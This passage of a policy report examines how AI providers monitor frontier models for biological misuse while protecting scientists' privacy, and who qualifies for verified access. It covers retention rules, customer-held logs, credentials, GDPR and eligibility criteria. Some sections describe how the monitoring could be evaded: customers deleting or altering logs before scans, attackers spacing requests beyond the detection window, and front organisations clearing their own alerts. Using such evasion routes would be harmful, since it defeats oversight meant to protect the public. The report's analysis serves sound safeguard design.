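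The list of verified users is itself dangerous, because a thief could use it to find accounts with access to the strongest models, and someone looking for a pathogen could use it to find laboratories and people to approach. Providers can limit this risk by recording that a passport passed the check and deleting the scan. Prompts are harder to do without because cross-session monitoring requires them, and this led to a long dispute between Anthropic and its business customers.

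### The dispute over 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping the prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days. It said this was because some misuse is visible only across many requests. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn retention on in any workspace where they wanted to use the new models. It made no difference to people using the consumer apps, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

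Anthropic's staff couldn't read the stored conversations by default, and the system logged every access by an approved reviewer in a record the reviewer couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted conversations after 30 days unless the law required otherwise or an automated system had flagged them. Its general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. If the automated system flags a virologist's harmless work, Anthropic may therefore keep her data much longer than other users' data.

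Many customers in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Whenever another company holds their data, they have to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal audit rules. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its secret test questions. Anthropic had acknowledged in a risk report that the data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It didn't impose the rule on its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

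Competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI said it would keep offering ZDR on its most capable models, and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR until the new system was ready. In the meantime, it exempted those customers from the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June. It presumably considered the extra risk tolerable for a few months.

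### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose our vaccine designer's employer uses EFS, and she spends two weeks asking Fable about a dangerous virus. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the system transfers her prompts and the model's answers to her employer's own cloud storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The employer holds the encryption keys and decides which staff can open the files, but Anthropic requires it to keep them for 30 days.

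Software then checks a rolling window of this traffic for signs of misuse, with older conversations dropping out as new ones come in. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the software does occasional 15-minute scans (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). If the employer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stay in its environment.

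If a scan finds a worrying pattern, the system creates a file called a Safety Case, which lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the conversations, but doesn't quote them. The employer's security team looks up the conversations, decides whether the designer's work is legitimate and reports back to Anthropic. The team can ask her laboratory about the project, so it may clear a false alarm faster than an outsider could.

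In September, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to the customer without requiring review by its own employees. Turow has since added that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversations.

### How OpenAI's system compares

PSP also looks for patterns across related requests while the conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company is developing another option, in which OpenAI would store the conversations but only the customer would hold the keys. When the software identifies a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI the conversations to appeal. The one exception to ZDR is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material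 for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage under the planned option |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Storage period | 30 days | OpenAI's August announcement gives none |
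| What the provider's staff receive | An alert and monitoring metadata | The category and severity of the risk |
| Who reads flagged conversations | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares them |
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta for eligible customers | Rollout reportedly under way since September |

Anthropic opened the EFS beta on 23 November. It covers the platforms of Anthropic, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's to follow, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). There is less evidence that PSP is in use. OpenAI planned to start using it in September, and *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that it did.

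### Whether this amounts to zero retention

Anthropic says EFS combines the privacy of ZDR with monitoring over time. That is a fair description if privacy means keeping Anthropic's employees from reading the text. But under ordinary ZDR, the provider keeps no copy after the model has answered, whereas EFS requires someone to keep one for a month. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says of PSP that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The monitoring software also has to read the conversations, even if no employee of the provider can.

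A hacker can steal a stored copy, and a court can demand it. In the New York Times' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the suit has also forced OpenAI to produce 20 million chats. OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. A customer using EFS has a month of logs, which a court could order the customer to hand over. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a court could also obtain those logs in a suit against the AI company.

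If a small biotech company triggers a severe biological alert, the provider learns something about the company's research from the alert alone. Willing advises customers to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts.

OpenAI is testing a stronger protection, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing, inside isolated hardware whose security others can verify independently. This could stop OpenAI's staff from seeing a prompt even while the model is answering it, but customers would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the software that checks for abuse. In the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates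 among the challenges of such systems. Somebody has to check every update because the new version could send out data that the old one kept inside.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

If the customer is a front organisation, its reviewers will clear the case. The alert to Anthropic helps a little, because Anthropic might become suspicious of a customer that cleared dozens of cases. But it couldn't read the conversations to check whether the explanations were true.

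A provider could suspend an account based on the alert alone. Since real attacks are rare, most of the suspended accounts would probably belong to legitimate scientists. Under OpenAI's system, our vaccine designer's employer could appeal by sharing her conversations. Sharing them is voluntary, but the employer may feel it has no choice if her project depends on the model. The scientists whose harmless work most resembles an attack would then lose privacy most often. A reviewer outside both companies and bound to confidentiality could read the disputed conversations instead, though neither company's announcement provides for one.

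A dishonest customer might also delete or change its logs before the next scan, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how EFS would detect this. The linked hashes that Berke and colleagues propose for biological design tools would reveal such changes if someone other than the customer kept a copy of the latest hash.

An attacker could work slowly to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of interaction, which could exceed 30 days. In September, Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said how long its rolling window was or shown that detection required specifically 30 days. A longer window would catch slower attacks but would expose more research if someone stole the logs.

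As a compromise, a provider could delete the text of conversations and keep only a list of the harmful capabilities an account has obtained, as Isak and Dressman's Magnet does. A thief who stole the list would find no unpublished results in it. But the list would still link a scientist to steps towards a weapon, and without the conversations she would have trouble proving that an entry was wrong.

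### Studying groups of conversations

Providers can also look for patterns across many conversations without having staff read individual ones. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations, so that analysts see only broader patterns.

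Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. It also found harmless topics that its classifiers had flagged, such as combat statistics in fantasy games. The same method could show how often a classifier blocks virologists, without anyone reading a particular virologist's work.

Clio is less suited to catching a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides anyone whose requests don't resemble other people's. If the provider lowered it, a group's description might identify the only laboratory working on a rare virus. Enforcement also requires tracing a suspicious group back to its accounts, which removes much of the privacy. Anthropic left out certain organisations with zero-retention agreements, so it couldn't have used Clio to find misuse by them.

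### Proving a qualification without giving a name

A provider can use cryptography to verify users without collecting their names. In an anonymous credential system, our vaccine designer's university would check her identity and biosafety training, then sign a digital certificate that she keeps on her own device. When she asks a restricted question, her device sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid certificate, without revealing anything else in it. The provider checks the proof against the university's public key.

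With the most private kind of credential, the provider can't tell that two proofs came from the same person. That would prevent monitoring across sessions, because each request would seem to come from someone new. A credential can instead give a user a different fixed pseudonym for each provider. OpenAI and Anthropic would each see a long-term user, but they couldn't tell that it was the same person. Each could monitor the user's history on its own service and ban the user without knowing their name.

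Pseudonyms weaken deterrence, however, because users who can't be traced have less to fear. Some designs let an independent body reveal a user's name under agreed conditions, such as a court order. This restores some deterrence, but users have to trust that body, and thieves or governments may try to get names from it.

The proof also protects identity less well in a small field. If only 40 people in a country hold a particular certificate, a user who proves she has one must be one of those 40, and a draft paper pasted into the chat may identify her. The credential is only as trustworthy as the institution that issued it, and a front organisation could certify its own staff. The user could also lend her credential to someone else, although tying it to a secure chip in her phone would make this harder.

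European Union law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the wallet must let users disclose only selected facts about themselves. The wallet could replace a passport scan, but laboratories would still need an agreed way to certify biosafety training, and AI providers would have to accept that certification.

### What data protection law requires

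The main European privacy rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The GDPR protects information about identifiable people, which includes a scientist's account records and any patient data in her prompts. A provider must collect no more of this information than it needs, delete it when the need ends, and not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. The GDPR doesn't protect a protein sequence as such, and it doesn't generally ban keeping data for 30 days, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data under Anthropic's June policy violated GDPR requirements is too broad.

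The provider also needs a legal basis for safety monitoring. It would probably claim a legitimate interest, and would then have to show that the monitoring is necessary and that users' rights don't outweigh that interest. Monitoring isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work about as well. If EFS turns out to detect misuse as well as storage at Anthropic did, providers may find it harder to justify keeping the data themselves.

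Stricter rules cover health data and the use of biometric data to identify someone, as when software compares a selfie with a passport photo. Explicit consent can justify using either kind of data, but people must be free to refuse. That freedom is doubtful if refusing means losing access to the best model, so a provider would be wise to offer another way to prove identity.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. By the same reasoning, an alert that almost always leads to suspension might count, even if an employee formally approves each suspension. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected is generally entitled to human review. But a reviewer at the provider could hardly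 judge our vaccine designer's case without reading the conversations that EFS and PSP are designed to keep from them.

In the United States, privacy rules depend more on the kind of data and the state. A hospital generally needs a contract with particular safeguards before giving an AI provider identifiable patient records, and Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face scans.

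In the EU, business customers usually decide why and how their staff's data are processed, and the AI provider acts on their instructions under a contract. Under OpenAI's standard data-processing terms (OpenAI, 2025), customers in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with its Irish company. If a provider analyses the same data for its own safety purposes, it may become directly responsible for that analysis, including for telling users about it.

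Systems like EFS protect a scientist's prompts from the provider by putting them where her employer can read them, so the employer has duties too. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. Our vaccine designer may be glad that Anthropic can't read her unpublished results. But if she wants to ask Claude how to report a safety violation in her laboratory, she might prefer that someone at Anthropic read the question rather than her employer's security team.

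## Who is admitted, who is left out and who decides

Our vaccine designer's employer can apply for access on her behalf. Many biologists have no such employer, and others work at institutions that the verified-access programmes don't yet cover. The eligibility rules therefore affect who can do advanced biology with the strongest models, and so far AI companies have written most of those rules.

### How far access widened in 2026

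The companies first admitted American organisations, but OpenAI now accepts applicants from other countries. It accepts customers on its Business agreement as well as its Enterprise one, which should help smaller companies. Anthropic's life-science programme was invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), but by late November life scientists could apply without an invitation.

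| Applicant | Route to GPT-Rosalind in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Applies directly |
| Laboratory at a US university | The head of the laboratory applies, or the university does if it has an Enterprise agreement |
| Laboratory at a university elsewhere | Needs an agreement with OpenAI or a suitable biodefence project |
| Doctoral student | Depends on a supervisor or the university |
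| Scientist without an institution | No general route |

The biodefence route is the most open. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites academics and others to propose defensive projects, such as medical countermeasures. According to Kindora, a grant-listing site, the programme provides free API use and covers every country where OpenAI supports its API. A disease surveillance team in Nairobi could therefore apply, but a cancer laboratory in the same city would need an agreement with OpenAI.

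Anthropic has also made its ordinary models cheaper for scientists around the world. Its *Expanding support for scientists*, from August, offers 10,000 free or discounted seats for a year. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution has to register and can then add the other researchers. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners in this effort. But this support doesn't loosen any safeguards, so Fable could still block most of the work of a biology laboratory with a free subscription.

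Support for general models often depends on academic status too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires applicants to have a faculty or postdoctoral post in a supported country and a relevant publication from the past three years. This leaves out doctoral students and may leave out scientists returning from a long career break.

These rules could reinforce existing advantages. If better models help admitted laboratories publish more, those publications will make their next applications stronger. Laboratories in the Rosalind Academic Plan may also get weaker privacy than companies, because OpenAI doesn't automatically give these laboratories its enterprise data protections.

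### The objection to corporate and government gatekeepers

Some critics say companies and governments should not make these decisions at all. One is Robert Malone, a physician who did early research on mRNA and later became a prominent critic of Covid-19 vaccines. In *The AI They Don't Want You to Have*, published in Malone News, he asks why a capability is too dangerous for "independent scientists, small laboratories, entrepreneurs, citizen researchers" but safe for governments and the institutions they trust.

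Malone argues that those institutions haven't earned this trust. He accuses US agencies of funding risky virus research and then resisting attempts by Congress to find out about it. He also argues that "the government" is a collection of agencies, contractors and universities, each with its own conflicts of interest. In his view, giving them control creates "a concentration of power" that moves the risk without removing it, and makes public oversight harder because outsiders can't examine what the models do.

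Malone's claim that US-supported research contributed to the virus behind Covid-19 is heavily disputed, but his argument about AI doesn't depend on it. The anthrax case is enough to show that a respected institution can employ someone dangerous. That is a good reason to check approved institutions more closely, but a weaker reason to open the models to everyone, because people outside institutions can be dangerous too and often have nobody supervising their work.

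Scientists who support some restrictions raise a milder form of the objection. The researchers who proposed controls on pathogen data in *Science* also wrote that biosecurity concerns should not exclude people from "less wealthy institutions or nations", Newsmax reported. They accept that someone has to control access, but they want governments to make sure that access doesn't depend on wealth.

The companies' commercial interests strengthen the objection. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, Anthropic plans to start its own drug programmes, has the chief executive of the drug company Novartis on its board, and reportedly bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million. Anthropic says it will work on diseases the industry finds financially unattractive, which would reduce the overlap with its customers. Still, a small company that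 applies for access to Mythos may have to describe its research to a future competitor. No evidence suggests that Anthropic has used applications this way, but a firm rule separating its reviewers from its drug researchers would give applicants more reason to trust it.

### Gatekeepers that biologists already accept

Supporters of verification reply that biology has had gatekeepers for decades. At Stanford, researchers need approval from a biosafety panel to work with many pathogens and most kinds of engineered DNA. The panel's rules, set out in Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024* (2024), apply no matter who funds the project. The panel can approve a protocol, require changes, or withhold approval from all or part of it. Our vaccine designer probably went through a similar review before she grew her first virus, and she may also have had to satisfy the company that made her DNA.

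The comparison shows that scientists can work under supervision, but not that an AI company is the right supervisor. A biosafety panel usually includes people who know the laboratory and can suggest a safer way to do an experiment. An AI company's reviewers may never have met the applicant, and they have more reason to protect the company from blame than to help a project succeed.

Public law also gives scientists more protection. In the United States, anyone who wants to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must pass a federal security check, and the law lists the grounds that disqualify people, such as certain criminal convictions. Someone who is denied access has 180 days to appeal in writing and can then challenge the agency's final decision in court. OpenAI's guidance describes no comparable appeal for applicants it turns down.

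DNA synthesis companies are a closer match, because they are private and much of their screening is voluntary. A customer refused by one company can try another, which is bad for security but limits the harm from a mistaken refusal. Far fewer companies offer frontier AI models, so a mistaken refusal by one of them matters more.

AI programmes also differ from most existing gatekeepers, which control materials and experiments. Someone without permission to handle a dangerous virus may still read almost everything scientists have published about it. AI programmes restrict help with understanding and planning, and critics can reasonably say this is closer to restricting a library. The comparison with a laboratory works better the more the model's answers resemble working instructions, but it works poorly for the antibody question, which the designer might answer from a textbook.

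Feldman and colleagues modelled their scheme on banks' customer checks, but these checks can exclude people. When turning a customer away is cheaper than investigating them, a bank has a reason to avoid whole groups or countries. The European Union responded partly by giving legal residents a right to a basic payment account. Qualified scientists have no similar right to use an AI model, because AI companies can generally choose their customers.

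### What governments require and what they request

The US government intervened most directly through its June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country. The order therefore also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

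In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of its kind and noted Anthropic's complaint that it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. Companies have few ways to contest such an order, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Government control doesn't always bring the protections that make other gatekeepers in biology easier to accept.

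Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Applicants to Anthropic's own programmes could reasonably ask the company for a process that meets the same standards.

Much of the government's influence is less formal. Before the June order, the administration had chosen a voluntary approach to AI over mandatory licensing, according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. But it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners the administration had approved. OpenAI agreed to a limited release but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

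Government officials have also helped to design or run verification programmes, including Anthropic's for life scientists. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reviews every applicant for its least restricted tier with the government, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Officials may know about threats that a company can't see, so their advice could prevent serious mistakes. But if Anthropic rejected a foreign laboratory on that advice, the laboratory might never learn who had objected. It could also challenge the decision only as a private company's, even if an official had effectively made it.

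Other laws affect identity-based access less directly. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but this concerned people renting computing power, not people using a finished model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its voluntary code of practice lists restricting API access to vetted users as one way to do so. This gives companies some legal support for verifying users but doesn't require it.

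Some laws limit how a provider may use information about identity. Britain's Equality Act, for example, generally forbids service providers to discriminate by nationality unless another law requires it. It's unclear how far the Act would apply to an American company's vetting programme. A rule based on a project's risks and a laboratory's safety controls would be easier to defend than one based on nationality, and more relevant to biosecurity.

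### What a defensible procedure would contain

Writing for NTI, Carter and Butchello recommend balancing security with equitable access. They want platforms to use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" and developers to record what they learn from running access schemes. Applicants should be able to tell from the criteria whether applying is worthwhile and what evidence to send.

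Anthropic's cybersecurity programme comes closer to this than either biology programme. Anthropic publishes the types of organisation that can apply for each tier, the work each tier permits and roughly how long a review takes. For its life-science programme, it mostly refers to legitimate research in general terms. OpenAI published three criteria for the GPT-Rosalind preview, but a three-person company might not know how to show that it has controls against insider misuse when its founders would have to supervise themselves.

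A provider should also consider why an applicant's account has triggered safeguards. Anthropic tells users that a block isn't by itself evidence of a policy violation. Reviewers need to apply the same principle, because the scientists who most need verified access have probably had the most requests blocked.

Applicants who are refused also need to know why. US lenders have to give specific reasons when they deny credit. An AI provider could similarly explain that it couldn't confirm the applicant's affiliation, or that the laboratory's account security was too weak. These explanations would help honest applicants fix the problem and would reveal little to an attacker. If the provider suspects deception, it may need to withhold the details, but it could show them to an independent reviewer.

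An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision, with a biologist available to judge the science. The rules of Anthropic's free-credits scheme make the company's decisions "final and binding". That is reasonable for a scheme that gives away a limited number of credits, but harder to justify when a refusal prevents someone from using a model in their work. Applicants may also need some access while they wait. Security firms that qualify for Anthropic's middle tier, Red Team Access, get the lower tier, Defense Access, during the review. A biology programme could do something similar for lower-risk research.

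People without an institution need another way to show a track record. Anthropic may admit individual security researchers to Defense Access if they have reported vulnerabilities before. Biologists could provide publications, references from scientists who know their work, or sponsorship from a community laboratory. A sponsoring laboratory would have to supervise them, since a reference is little evidence that someone handles pathogens safely.

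Even if such a route exists, it may not give people much. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says every tier includes the company's most capable models, but the safeguards differ greatly between tiers. Help Net Security reports a test in which Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations under Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. Under Defense Access it completed only four, and safeguards interrupted the other 46. Defense Access isn't meant for simulated attacks, so this gap is partly intentional. Still, a biology programme should test whether people in its lowest tier can finish the work they were admitted to do.

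Finally, an auditor should check whether mistakes affect applicants from some countries or types of institution more than others. Reviewers may find it harder to recognise a small university abroad or to read evidence in another language. Comparing approval rates isn't enough, because the applicants may differ in other ways. The auditor could have independent experts reassess a sample of refused applications with the country and institution hidden. The auditor could also submit matched applications that differ in only one detail, as researchers do to study discrimination in hiring. The provider would have to agree to this test without telling its reviewers which applications were fictional.

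An audit comparing wrongful refusals between groups needs enough applicants to give a meaningful result. If a provider wrongly refused 5% of qualified applicants from wealthy countries and 20% of those from poorer ones, an auditor would need about 75 qualified applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A new programme might not have 75 from any one country outside the United States, so early audits would have to group countries together. If hardly anyone from a region applies, the auditor should also ask whether scientists there knew about the programme and could meet its conditions, because the refusal rate doesn't include people who never apply.
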